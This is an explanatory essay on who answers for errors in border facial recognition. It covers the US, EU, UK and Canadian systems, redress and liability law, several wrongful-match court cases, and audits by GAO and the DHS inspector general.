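CBP extended face scanning to local police with its Mobile Identify app, which appeared in Google's app store on 30 October 2025. The app was for officers who carry out immigration work under agreements with ICE. It displayed instructions either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*. CBP withdrew the app in December.

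By then ICE had its own version, the ICE Task Force Module, with a listed launch date of 24 September 2025. The public learned of it only in June 2026, from *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* (Cox, 2026). The module searches more than 250 million government records, including visa records and TVS, and DHS keeps each photograph for 15 years. Its users would probably be officers in a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

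After a scan, the app shows the officer either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. This helps privacy by limiting how much a local officer learns about a stranger. But an officer who sees only an instruction or a code has no photograph to compare with the person's face, so catching a false match depends on whoever answers at ICE, who can't see the person.

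Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project said the threshold analysis left it unclear whether officers need a reason to stop someone before scanning them. Wessler called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and said it ignored the harm that false matches could do when thousands of officers use the app. The analysis does acknowledge that an officer might photograph a US citizen. No local council or state legislature had to approve the app before an officer could do this, although a police force does have to choose to work with ICE.

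### How the EU lets police into the Entry/Exit System

European legislators allowed police to search the EES in the same 2017 regulation that created it, and set the conditions there. The search must concern terrorism or another serious crime, defined as an offence on an EU list with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It must be necessary and proportionate in a specific case, and the police must have reasonable grounds to think the data will help. They can search with a face or fingerprints to identify an unknown suspect or victim.

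Police officers send a written request with reasons to a central access point, an office that runs the search for them after checking that the request meets the conditions. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the office can search first and check within seven working days. If it then finds that the search was unjustified, the police must erase what they received. Each country must also report each year how many requests its police made and how many led to an identification.

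A country may put the central access point in the same organisation as the police who make the requests, provided that it acts independently and takes no instructions from them. This is a weak point in the safeguard, because staff might find it awkward to refuse colleagues. Even so, someone other than the investigator has to read the reasons for each search, which Mobile Fortify doesn't require.

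Immigration authorities have easier access, and they are the closer comparison with ICE. The regulation lets them search the EES inside the country, even far from the border, to check a visitor's identity or right to stay, without going through the central access point. Their access differs from ICE's because legislators voted for this use before the system existed and because the database contains no EU citizens.

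### British searches of passport photographs

The Home Office holds photographs of British passport holders and, in a separate database, of foreigners who have applied to enter or stay. Its guidance *Handling facial image search requests from within the Home Office* (Home Office, 2026), revised on 28 August, explains how border and immigration officers can request a comparison of an unknown person's photograph with either collection. Police forces can also request searches, which the department handles under separate guidance.

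An officer must first try every reasonable alternative, including the databases they can already use. A manager, normally a Senior Executive Officer, then approves the request. The August revision made this grade requirement clearer on the request form. The Silver commander who can stop a live deployment has the same minimum grade. Specialist staff at the Passport Office or the Immigration Fingerprint Bureau then decide whether the request meets the criteria and carry out the search.

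Some immigration and border teams can search the immigration photographs without sending a request to the bureau, but they have to record each search and follow the same criteria. The software rates possible matches as high, medium or low. According to the guidance, these ratings are "not definitive" and a second officer must confirm the match. Thompson said ICE officials had told him nearly the opposite.

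The permitted purposes are less clear than the procedure. According to one passage, the department has limited searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life. The next chapter also allows them for border security, customs revenue, immigration and nationality matters, and to check whether someone has obtained anything they are not entitled to. The first passage may have come from the guidance for police requests. An official who relied on it would reject many searches that the next chapter allows.

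No Act of Parliament sets these conditions for passport photographs. The Passport Office holds and searches the photographs under common law and the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise without a statute. The Home Office can therefore widen the purposes for which they are used by publishing a new version of its guidance.

| Search | Who approves it | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
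| Mobile Fortify | The agent with the phone | Immigration enforcement |
| ICE Task Force Module | The local officer with the phone | Immigration enforcement for ICE |
| EES, by police | A central access point, afterwards in urgent cases | Terrorism and other serious crime |
| EES, by immigration authorities | The authority itself | Checking identity and the right to stay |
| UK passport photographs, by border and immigration officers | A manager, then Passport Office staff | Border, immigration, nationality, crime and several others |
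| UK immigration photographs, by teams with direct access | The officer, with a second officer confirming any match | The same |

### From single matches to profiles

The House Intelligence Committee wants CBP to build traveller profiles from land-border biometrics, Kimery reported in September 2026. CBP now uses face matching mainly to check whether a traveller is the person who is supposed to be crossing. To build a profile, it would also have to link one person's crossings over months or years and draw conclusions from the pattern. Someone who commutes across the Mexican border 250 days a year would generate 500 crossings for officials to analyse.

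Agencies are already combining border records with information from elsewhere. Court records from Maine show how ICE's files on people can feed into CBP's border screening, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. CBP repeatedly checks Global Entry members against the Automated Targeting System, even when they have no plans to travel. A complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center alleges that DHS recorded people who were lawfully watching its agents and then used the records to cancel their Global Entry membership. DHS has denied keeping a database of protesters, although Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the department had used facial recognition on them.

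Given how broadly DHS reads its 2025 rule, CBP could probably begin building profiles without a new law. Its privacy officers would have to decide whether profiling needs a new impact assessment and public notice. They decided that the existing documents were enough for Mobile Fortify.

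## Who answers to a traveller when the match is wrong?

Travellers whom a border system misidentifies can usually ask officials to correct the record. They are much less likely to get compensation, and in the United States they have almost no chance of making the individual border officer pay. EU law makes national governments liable for mishandled data. The US government accepts liability for some of its employees' wrongs, but probably not for a badly chosen match threshold. In Canada, two refugees lost their status over a photograph comparison and couldn't find out how the government had done the comparison.

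A false match can harm someone who was never near the camera. If an impostor gets through with a stolen passport, official records show the real owner entering a country, and perhaps never leaving. A false non-match usually delays the traveller and occasionally makes them miss a flight.

The software can also match a face correctly to a record that is wrong. *When facial recognition does not 'recognise'* (Raposo, 2023) mentions a man whom police held for six days and attributes this to a mismatch. The man appears to be Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police arrested in Buenos Aires in 2019. The cameras had recognised him correctly, but someone had put his identity number on the wanted list instead of that of another man with the same name, so a better algorithm would not have helped him.

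Even with a correct match and a correct record, an officer can draw the wrong conclusion or ignore a document that contradicts it.

| Error | Who could have prevented it | Who is legally responsible | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | Officials who set the threshold and gallery; the software's supplier; an officer who compares the face with the passport | US: the federal government, for some acts of its staff. EU: the country running the check | US: complain to DHS; claim damages from the government. EU: ask for a correction; complain to the data protection regulator; sue the state |
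| False non-match | Officials who chose the camera and threshold; staff who can check the passport by hand | US: the government for its officers, the airline for its gate staff. EU: the country running the check | Show the passport or offer fingerprints, then complain; compensation for a missed flight is doubtful |
| Wrong stored record | Whoever entered the data, or failed to | US: the agency that keeps the record. EU: the country responsible for the entry | US: citizens and permanent residents can demand a correction, others can only ask. EU: apply to any participating country |
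| Wrong decision by an officer | The officer, a supervisor, and the officials who wrote the instructions | US: usually the government and rarely the officer. EU: the officer's country | US: claim damages; few ways to appeal a refusal of entry. EU: appeal under national law |

### Complaining to the Department of Homeland Security

The main American complaints route is the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Congress told the department in 2004 to let travellers appeal and correct wrong information, and TRIP accepts applications from both citizens and foreigners. CBP's Information Center also takes questions about face matching.

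Finding TRIP takes travellers some effort. People who commented on the 2025 face-scanning rule wanted airport signs to include a contact for grievances. U.S. Customs and Border Protection agreed that travellers should know how to seek redress, but replied that signs have limited space. The signs direct people to the agency's biometrics website, which links to the DHS website, where they can file a TRIP complaint. At some ports, signs and leaflets give the contact details.

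The September 2025 version of the Department of Homeland Security's *Traveler Inquiry Form* has no box for a failed or false face match, so a traveller who suspects one must tick "Other" or explain it in the description of the incident. The form does have boxes for people whom officers sent for further screening, refused entry or delayed, and for people who got an "X" at a kiosk. Applicants must write in English and attach a copy of an unexpired identity document with a legible photograph. Each member of a family must send a separate application, which the department estimates takes about half an hour.

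The missing box also makes it harder to count complaints about face matching. CBP's privacy officer once said that the agency would investigate a pattern of complaints about racial bias, but staff would have to find that pattern in the free-text answers.

Officials designed much of TRIP around names. A successful applicant gets a redress number to give when booking. Virgin Australia's *Redress Number information* tells passengers that the US government's Secure Flight programme uses the number to avoid confusing them with people with similar names on a watchlist. The number is unlikely to help someone whose face resembles another person's, because the camera compares faces whether or not the passenger has a redress number. To prevent a false match from recurring, CBP would have to replace a stored photograph, change the threshold or attach a warning to the record.

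TRIP staff may also lack the evidence to work out what happened. CBP deletes the gallery from its outside cloud service within 12 hours of a traveller's arrival or departure. It also deletes a US citizen's live photograph within 12 hours, unless the citizen belongs to Global Entry. A citizen who complains a week later therefore can't expect anyone to repeat the comparison. CBP keeps a foreign traveller's photograph for up to 14 days in its own cloud and sends it to the main DHS biometric database, where some records stay for 75 years. Keeping the photographs longer makes a foreigner's complaint easier to investigate but gives the traveller less privacy.

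### Citizens and foreigners under privacy law

The Privacy Act of 1974 gives US citizens and permanent residents the right to see federal records about themselves and ask for corrections. If the agency refuses, the person can request a review, add a statement of disagreement to the file, and sue. Agencies can exempt law enforcement records from some of these requirements, and DHS has done so for parts of several travel databases.

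Other foreigners have no such right under the Privacy Act itself. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 extended some of it to citizens of certain allied countries, but mainly for records that those countries or companies there had sent to American law enforcement. A photograph that CBP took at an American airport doesn't obviously qualify. CBP invites any "individual" to send it a Privacy Act request to amend their travel history, so it may correct a tourist's record anyway, but if it doesn't, the tourist can't sue under that Act.

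A foreign visitor can still request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is open to anyone, and then report any mistakes to TRIP. In practice, the Privacy Act may do little more for a citizen who wants compensation. A court can award damages only if the agency broke the Act intentionally or wilfully. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that these damages don't cover emotional distress, so a citizen who spent a frightening afternoon in an interview room would need to show a financial loss.

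### Claiming money from the US government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people, including foreigners, sue the US government over its employees' wrongful acts, roughly as they could sue a private employer under the law of the state where the act happened. They must first send a claim to the agency, normally within two years, and can sue if the agency rejects it or takes longer than six months. A judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

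Congress allows claims for false arrest and false imprisonment by federal law enforcement officers, which would cover many wrongful detentions at a border. But it excludes claims over an official's "discretionary function". Courts decide whether that exclusion applies by asking whether a rule left the official any choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy.

That exclusion probably protects the most important decisions in face matching. An official who sets a match threshold weighs delays to honest passengers against the risk of admitting an impostor. Grother and colleagues wrote that the acceptable number of false matches at a boarding gate is essentially a policy issue, which would help the government's lawyers argue that the exclusion applies.

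A traveller has a better case when an employee breaks a mandatory rule. CBP says staff "should" check the passport by hand if the system fails to match someone, and a court could read "should" as advice. "Must" would help a claimant more, and Directive 026-11, which prohibited enforcement action based solely on a match, would have helped more still. If DHS has dropped the directive, it has removed a safeguard and probably made itself harder to sue.

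The Supreme Court made these claims more difficult in June 2025 in *Martin v. United States*, which arose from an FBI raid on the wrong house in Atlanta. The family argued that Congress's permission to sue over officers' assaults and false arrests overrides the exclusion for policy choices. The justices disagreed and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the agents had made that kind of choice, a question that could also arise when an officer misidentifies a traveller.

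The Act doesn't cover events in foreign countries. CBP inspects some passengers at airports in Canada and elsewhere before they fly to the United States, so a traveller its officers wrongly detain in Toronto can't use the Act.

It also doesn't cover airline gate agents, who aren't federal employees. Airlines asked DHS to protect them from lawsuits over discrimination and privacy breaches under the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. DHS refused to issue "a blanket liability protection" and told them to work with their suppliers on certification for particular devices. Airlines could therefore, at least in theory, face claims about matches CBP made. But a passenger who misses a flight would still need a legal basis for a claim. The American rules that make airlines pay passengers they leave behind cover overbooking, not camera failures.

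Visitors can do very little about a refusal of entry. The Visa Waiver Program lets tourists from most of Western Europe travel without a visa, but in return they give up the right to contest the officer's decision, except by claiming asylum.

### Why a Kentucky detective can face a lawsuit

On 6 November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, says Kilmer relied solely on face recognition to identify him as the man who had presented a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Osorio went to jail in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following year after he showed he had not been at the bank.

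Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith ruled that it did not protect him at this stage. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to think no one would have issued the arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. According to the complaint, Kilmer's force treats a match only as a lead.

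Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith has not decided whether he broke the law. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but it makes clear that an officer who relies on a match alone may have to defend that decision personally.

A CBP officer who arrested a traveller because of a wrong facial recognition match would very probably not have to answer to that traveller in court. Lawsuits over such arrests, the subject of *A Bottom-Up Approach to AI Facial Recognition Technology Wrongful Arrests* (Ishmael, 2025), normally rely on section 1983 of the federal civil rights laws. That section applies to people who use state or local authority, and Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officers.

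The Supreme Court partly filled the gap in 1971, when *Bivens* allowed a man to seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home. It has since stopped allowing such claims in new kinds of cases. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border accused a Border Patrol agent of assaulting him. The court refused to let him seek damages under the Constitution, because it thought Congress better placed to decide when border agents should pay. It also considered the agency's internal complaints process a sufficient alternative, even though complainants can't take part in it or appeal. A judge could easily find TRIP sufficient too. In claims over ordinary wrongs such as false imprisonment, a 1988 law makes the government the defendant instead of the officer.

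Border officers can also stop and question an arriving traveller without any suspicion of wrongdoing, so a false match that leads to an hour of questions may not breach the Constitution. Meredith's reasoning is more relevant to arrests inside the country, such as the arrest of the woman in Oregon whom ICE's phone app matched to two wrong names. Her lawyers could cite it to argue that her detention was unlawful, but they would still have trouble using it to win damages from the agent.

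Congress has provided that local police acting under agreements with ICE count as federal officers for purposes of liability and immunity. A detective could therefore be sued under section 1983 over a face match in a cheque fraud case, but probably not over a face he scanned with ICE's app while working for ICE.

### False overstays in the European Union

Travellers' rights are clearer on paper in Europe. Regulation 2017/2226 requires each country to name an authority with central responsibility for the data that country handles in the Entry/Exit System (EES). A traveller who finds a mistake can ask any participating country to correct it, whichever country made the record. That country has to reply within 45 days. If it can't check the data alone, it must contact the responsible country within seven days, and officials there have 30 days to check. If they refuse a correction, they must explain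 why in writing, and the traveller can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court.

The regulation also entitles people of any nationality to compensation from the country responsible for the damage, unless that country proves that it did not cause the event that led to the damage. The Schengen border rules give travellers a separate right to appeal an officer's refusal of entry, though they normally have to leave while the appeal proceeds.

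The most likely serious error in the EES is a missing exit record, not a wrong face match. The system identifies overstayers from recorded entries and exits, so if an officer records a traveller's entry but nobody records the exit, the traveller appears never to have left. Biometric Update's *EU decides not to suspend the EES even as it admits difficulties* gives the example of a traveller who enters at a crossing that uses the system and leaves through one that has not yet adopted it.

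Suppose an American enters at Paris on 1 May, on a first visit in six months, and flies home on 10 May through an airport that fails to record the exit. The 90 days run out on 29 July, so on 30 July the EES lists the visitor as an overstayer, although they left more than eleven weeks earlier. Without an exit on file, the EES keeps the record for five years instead of the usual three. An officer could refuse the traveller entry the following summer, and the face match would make the mistake more convincing by confirming that the record belongs to them.

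Travellers can rebut the record with credible evidence such as airline tickets. During the phased introduction, officers also stamped passports, so most people leaving through an unequipped crossing had a stamp to prove they had left. Since April 2026, travellers have had to rely more on their own paperwork, but few tourists keep a boarding pass for a year, and they may not know they need it until an officer questions them.

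When EU officials refused to suspend the whole system in the summer of 2026, they raised a reasonable concern about inconsistent use, but some crossings were already using the EES unevenly. Maynard (2026), in *Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One*, reports that operators at Dover, the Channel Tunnel and London's St Pancras station were still registering passengers manually months after the deadline because the software link to French systems was not ready. French police carry out these checks on British soil, so a passenger with a complaint about the record has to take it up with France or another EES country, not the British government, which can't correct it.

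Travellers could find it hard to get compensation for a missing exit record. The country of entry made an accurate record and the country of exit made none, so each has a possible defence, and a tourist might have to pursue both from another continent to recover the cost of a ruined holiday. The General Data Protection Regulation would help somewhat, because when several organisations share responsibility for damage from the same data processing, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and they can settle the shares between themselves afterwards. A lawyer would still have to persuade a court that an entry in Paris and a missing exit elsewhere were part of the same processing.

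### Barre v Canada

Travellers in Canada can ask a federal agency to correct a record under Canada's Privacy Act, and to attach a note to the record if it refuses. They can also sue the government for its employees' negligence, although Canadian courts, like American ones, exempt core policy decisions from liability. These remedies don't help much if the government won't reveal how it identified the traveller.

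Asha Barre and Alia Hosh, the applicants in *Barre v. Canada* (2022), had obtained refugee status as Somalis. The government later asked the Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal, to remove it, alleging that they were really Kenyans who had come to Canada to study. Its evidence included a comparison of the women's photographs with those of the Kenyans. The women suspected that the border agency had used Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of pictures from the internet, and argued that such software was unreliable for Black women. The tribunal allowed the government to keep its method secret, decided that the photographs looked alike and removed the women's status.

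Justice Avvy Go of the Federal Court overturned the decision and ordered a new hearing before a different member of the tribunal, but did not award the women compensation. She found that the tribunal had accepted the government's secrecy too readily, without a good explanation of why the law protected the information. She did not find that the agency had used Clearview, or that the women were Somali.

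The tribunal's own comparison of the photographs is the most troubling part. If software selected the Kenyans from a large collection, it would have found people who resembled the two women. Anyone comparing the pictures would then have seen a resemblance, but it would have proved much less than it seemed to. The tribunal couldn't judge how strong the evidence was without knowing whether software had chosen the photographs.

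Governments sometimes say that the manufacturer's trade secrets prevent them from explaining a match. In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal called the manufacturer's reluctance to disclose such information understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, whose equality duty was "non-delegable". A police force that can't get the information it needs from a supplier has therefore still failed in its duty. Raposo misreads the judgment as upholding the trade secrets argument.

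### Many hands and the nearest human

One difficulty in these cases is what Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the problem of many hands in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who had no idea what was happening, and that blaming the whole organisation lets each person in it feel innocent. He wanted people to ask instead what each official had done and known.

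In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to a system can take the blame when it fails, even if other people designed it and that person barely controlled it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

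The EES looks like a textbook case of the problem of many hands. Maynard describes the European Commission blaming national staffing, governments blaming the system's design, and eu-LISA able to blame both. He concludes that responsibility has become "structurally unassignable". This is convincing for airport queues, which are most of his evidence, because nobody publishes waiting times and staffing for each crossing. It is too strong for a traveller wrongly recorded as overstaying, because the regulation gives them somewhere to complain and a government to sue, however many officials contributed to the error.

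*Barre* fits neither theory well. One minister was clearly responsible for the case against the two women, and nobody was trying to blame a junior official. The women needed to know how the match was made, and the names of everyone involved would not have told them whether the agency had searched for lookalikes. If software was involved, the humans also shielded it from scrutiny, because the tribunal could say it had seen the resemblance for itself.

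Kilmer doesn't seem to fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone, which depends on the person having had little control. He resembles one in that he didn't design the software and is the only defendant mentioned in accounts of the case. But if Osorio's account is right, he had time to investigate, a policy that required him to, and a warrant application in which he could have explained the match. That would give him far more control than a border officer with three seconds to watch each gate.

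A case in Reno, Nevada, is harder to classify. A casino's cameras flagged Jason Killinger as a man it had banned, and a police officer named Jager arrested him even though Killinger had identity documents. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the complaint as saying that Jager "took full responsibility" when lawyers questioned him in January 2026. He agreed that the arrest should never have happened, because it lacked the necessary corroboration. Killinger's lawyers still blame a wider failure in the police department.

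The lawyers have a legal reason to allege systemic misuse, since an American city is liable under section 1983 only if its own policies or customs caused the violation. That allegation needs separate evidence, such as other arrests on the same basis or a lack of training. If the lawyers find it, Jager would still be at fault, but others would be more so, and his confession would help them by giving the city a convenient place to stop assigning blame.

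Elish's theory fits departure gates better than inspection desks. When CBP's system fails to match a passenger at the gate, the airline employee there is expected to check the passport by hand, and will probably hear the complaint if this causes a delay. The employee can't see the match score or change the threshold for a match. At the inspection desk, however, American law does nearly the opposite of what Elish feared, protecting the federal officer from damages so thoroughly that the traveller bears much of the harm from an error.

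### Does it matter whose name is on the decision?

Many lawyers would say that a traveller needs somebody to pay, and that an institution is better able to pay than an officer. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, studied 81 police forces and found that governments paid 99.98% of the money people won in civil rights suits from 2006 to 2011. The taxpayer nearly always pays, even when the claimant sues an individual.

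An institution can also change its rules. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 based on an uncorroborated face match, and the city settled with him for $300,000 in 2024, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). The city also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, a change that a judgment against one detective could not have achieved.

The case for institutional liability is stronger at a border because the errors are predictable. Raposo calculates that, with 219,458 people passing through Heathrow each day, a false positive rate of 0.01% would mean wrongly stopping about 22 of them. That is roughly 8,000 people a year. An agency that accepts such a rate has decided in advance to burden these travellers, even if every officer behaves perfectly. It would be fairer to compensate them automatically than to make each one prove negligence. In 1996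 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued for strict liability for faulty software, a similar approach in which the producer pays whether or not it was careless.

Nissenbaum also warned against confusing compensation with accountability. An agency that can pay for its mistakes out of a large budget may go on making them, and the official who chose the threshold may never have to explain the choice. The Home Office's internal register of who authorised each live deployment would help hold officials to account, although an innocent passenger would sue the department, not the official. Publishing the names of senior officials who approve thresholds would serve the same purpose without exposing every desk officer to lawsuits.

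A traveller is therefore better served by institutional liability, provided it exists. In the United States, courts have largely closed off suits against border officers, assuming that people have other remedies. The main remedy is a claim against the government, but Congress excluded policy choices from such claims. An American who misses a flight because CBP set its match threshold too high can complain to TRIP, the government's redress programme for travellers, but will probably have to pay for another ticket.

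## Do outside overseers find failures and get them fixed?

Outside overseers regularly find failures in border face matching, but most of them can only recommend fixes. American auditors got CBP to improve its signs and inspect more of its partners' equipment, but this took more than two years. They have had less success stopping contractors from copying travellers' pictures, a problem the DHS inspector general found at CBP in 2020 and again at TSA in 2026. European data protection regulators can order a system to stop, but the first compulsory audits of the Entry/Exit System (EES) may not come until late 2028.

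### What Congress's auditors changed at CBP

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the department it audits can't dismiss the GAO's head. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records and publishes most of its reports. It can't order an agency to do anything, but it follows up each recommendation for years and posts the outcome, which members of Congress can ask about at hearings.

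GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) examined CBP's checks at departure gates, which had reached 27 airports by May 2020. Privacy notices were sometimes out of date, incomplete or missing, so travellers couldn't always learn that they could decline the check. CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners for privacy and had no plan for auditing the rest. The software exceeded its accuracy goals, but airlines didn't photograph enough passengers to meet CBP's target of 97%. CBP officials also got no alert when performance fell below the minimum. DHS agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations.

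| What GAO recommended | What CBP did | Final status |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and current privacy notices | Listed its locations and the way to opt out on a website; trained call-centre staff | Implemented |
| Signs wherever it matches faces | Surveyed its sites and sent out clearer signs | Implemented |
| A plan to audit airlines and other partners | Wrote a plan and began inspections | Implemented |
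| A plan to photograph enough departing passengers | Dropped the requirement | Not implemented |
| Alerts when performance falls too low | Set up automatic reports and weekly sampling | Implemented |

By July 2022, nearly two years after the audit, CBP had carried out only two of the five recommendations, GAO told Congress. The total has since risen to four, which is a good result for an auditor that can't compel anyone, but "implemented" doesn't always mean that the work is complete. CBP made one inspection of partners' equipment in fiscal year 2020, covered five locations in 2021, made four inspections in 2022 and planned four more for 2023. At four a year, inspecting all 66 airports that now match faces at departure would take more than 16 years. GAO was still entitled to close the recommendation, because it had asked for a plan that CBP was carrying out, and CBP had one.

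The failed recommendation, which concerned CBP's 97% photography target, is more revealing. CBP set the target in 2017, when it thought it might own the cameras at departure gates. It later decided that it couldn't make airlines photograph everyone, partly because it didn't have the staff to stand at every gate. That fairly describes CBP's position, but the agency dealt with the missed target by dropping it, and DHS approved new requirements without it in November 2022.

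The new alerts also have a gap. CBP staff check two flights per airport each week to see how often the software matches passengers, and they get an alert if the system goes down or fails to build a gallery. But GAO doesn't mention any alert for false matches.

### Contractors who copied the pictures

The DHS inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The president appoints the inspector general, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. Joseph Cuffari has held the post since 2019. By law his staff can see the department's records. They publish their unclassified findings, but they too can only recommend changes.

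DHS OIG's *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) traces how about 184,000 pictures of travellers left CBP's control. CBP was testing cameras that photographed people in moving cars at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas. Its contractor, Unisys, had hired a smaller company, Perceptics, to install them. At least three times between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics asked for access to do maintenance, such as replacing lenses, and CBP and Unisys approved. Perceptics employees did the work, but they also plugged in an unencrypted hard drive, copied the pictures and took them to the company's office in Tennessee. According to Unisys, they did this to improve the system's performance.

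In May 2019 a hacker who had broken into Perceptics' network demanded 20 bitcoin. The company didn't pay, and the hacker put more than 9,000 files on the dark web. CBP found 19 of the travellers' pictures there. After removing duplicates, it estimated that Perceptics had held about 100,000 distinct pictures. Perceptics told Unisys about the attack. Unisys's contract required it to report within an hour, but it didn't promptly tell CBP, which found out about a week later from a news article.

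CBP had done a great deal on paper to prevent this, but the computer beside the cameras had an open USB port and held unencrypted pictures. Perceptics employees had completed their privacy training and signed the rules of behaviour. The contracts included the right clauses, and CBP had written 56 privacy documents while developing the entry-exit programme. Those documents did not identify the weakness, which a technician might have found in half an hour at the site.

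CBP agreed with all three recommendations, blocked the ports and checked equipment at four airports, where it found other potential weaknesses. It also maintained that it had met the requirements for protecting the data. It asked DHS OIG to close recommendations immediately, but the office kept all three open, in one case because CBP's new inspection plan didn't seem to cover the entry-exit programme specifically. CBP had suspended Perceptics from federal contracts in June 2019 but lifted the suspension that September, after the company signed an agreement intended to correct the risks.

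A very similar problem then turned up at TSA, where a company that supplied checkpoint machines could extract images of passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge, according to Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*. It had this access while it fixed faults and improved software. TSA had no policy on such access, no log of what left the system and no way to confirm that the company deleted it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a blog's account of the September audit. Nobody told passengers about the company's access. The machines' routine deletion of data worked properly.

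The inspector general called this a "significant weakness", according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. TSA accepted all three recommendations about the supplier, but one was still unresolved when the audit came out.

The inspector general addressed the 2020 recommendations to CBP but also sent the report to TSA's administrator, so TSA had six years' warning that a supplier might copy pictures during maintenance. DHS headquarters also received the report and was better placed than either agency to apply the same fix to both.

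### An unfinished framework and the office that was writing it

Early in 2025 the inspector general audited how DHS governs AI as a whole. Biometric Update reported that the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted but not finished a framework for assessing whether AI systems discriminate or infringe people's rights. Without it, DHS had no comprehensive way to assess those risks, including in face recognition.

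That March, DHS cut nearly all of the civil rights office's staff, along with two offices that handled complaints about detention and immigration services. It accused the three offices of obstructing immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, DHS committed to keep performing the offices' legally required duties, though with far fewer people. The civil rights office had investigated complaints and advised on policy from inside the department, though it never had the power to stop a system. Most of the people working on the framework have gone, so auditors have little chance of getting it finished.

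### When the results are secret

Cuffari announced the TSA audit in January 2025, after Senator Jeff Merkley and other members of both parties asked for one. Cuffari (2025) told Merkley that the audit would examine how far TSA's technology helped authenticate travellers' information and identify people of interest, and whether it protected privacy. The findings made public twenty months later covered only privacy.

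As part of the audit, the inspector general's staff tested checkpoints undercover to see whether TSA caught fraudulent documents and people of interest. The results are classified. TSA rejected one recommendation from this part of the audit, according to Bureaucracy Times, and the public can't find out what it was.

TSA has a decent reason to keep covert test results secret, because an impostor could use a published failure rate to judge the odds of getting through. But covert testing is the best way to measure how often someone gets through on another person's passport. TSA could publish whether the system met a stated target, or whether it caught more impostors than officers working alone, without revealing how the testers tried to beat it.

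Some critics doubted from the start that Cuffari would press TSA hard. Biometric Update's *New TSA facial recognition audit faces skepticism* reported allegations that he had withheld important reports. But by early 2026 he was accusing DHS's leaders of obstructing him, most seriously over an audit of how TSA screens passengers for weapons and explosives.

That audit covered airport security screening, not facial recognition, but it shows how secrecy can prevent repairs as well as public debate. Undercover investigators had tried to get simulated weapons or explosives past screeners, and had raised concerns about a 2025 policy that lets passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that on 18 September 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, restricted a key finding to 13 people. The list included three members of Congress and seven DHS employees,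 but nobody from the leadership of TSA, the agency that had to fix the problem.

Cuffari's office issued the final report on 1 November. Federal law and DHS policy gave the department 90 days, until the end of January, to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but it didn't reply. Noem told Congress that TSA had already carried out every recommendation, but on 4 March 2026 Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this, written or oral. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, said that GAO couldn't get the report either. The recommendations were still unresolved in late March, when Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem.

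Noem's testimony could have been true if one of the seven DHS employees had ordered TSA to make changes without showing it the report. But Cuffari asked for records of any such changes, and DHS could have shown whether the testimony was true by sending them. TSA did respond to the 2026 face-matching audit, so DHS can evidently classify findings and still share them with the agency that has to act on them.

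### An inspector inside the department

The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security stop an audit or investigation by the inspector general in certain circumstances. The inspector general would then have to tell Congress within 30 days. No Secretary has ever done so, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026). But in a February letter to Secretary Noem, Duckworth (2026), a Democrat, accused the department of repeatedly reminding the inspector general's office of this power while demanding a list of all its work, including criminal investigations.

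DHS confirmed that it had asked for the list. Its general counsel, James Percival, denied that he or Noem had tried to halt anything. He wanted the list so that Noem could judge "whether it might ever be appropriate to exercise that power", The Hill (2026) reported. The request is likely to make auditors nervous, but his reading of the law is reasonable, since a Secretary can't decide whether to stop an audit she doesn't know about.

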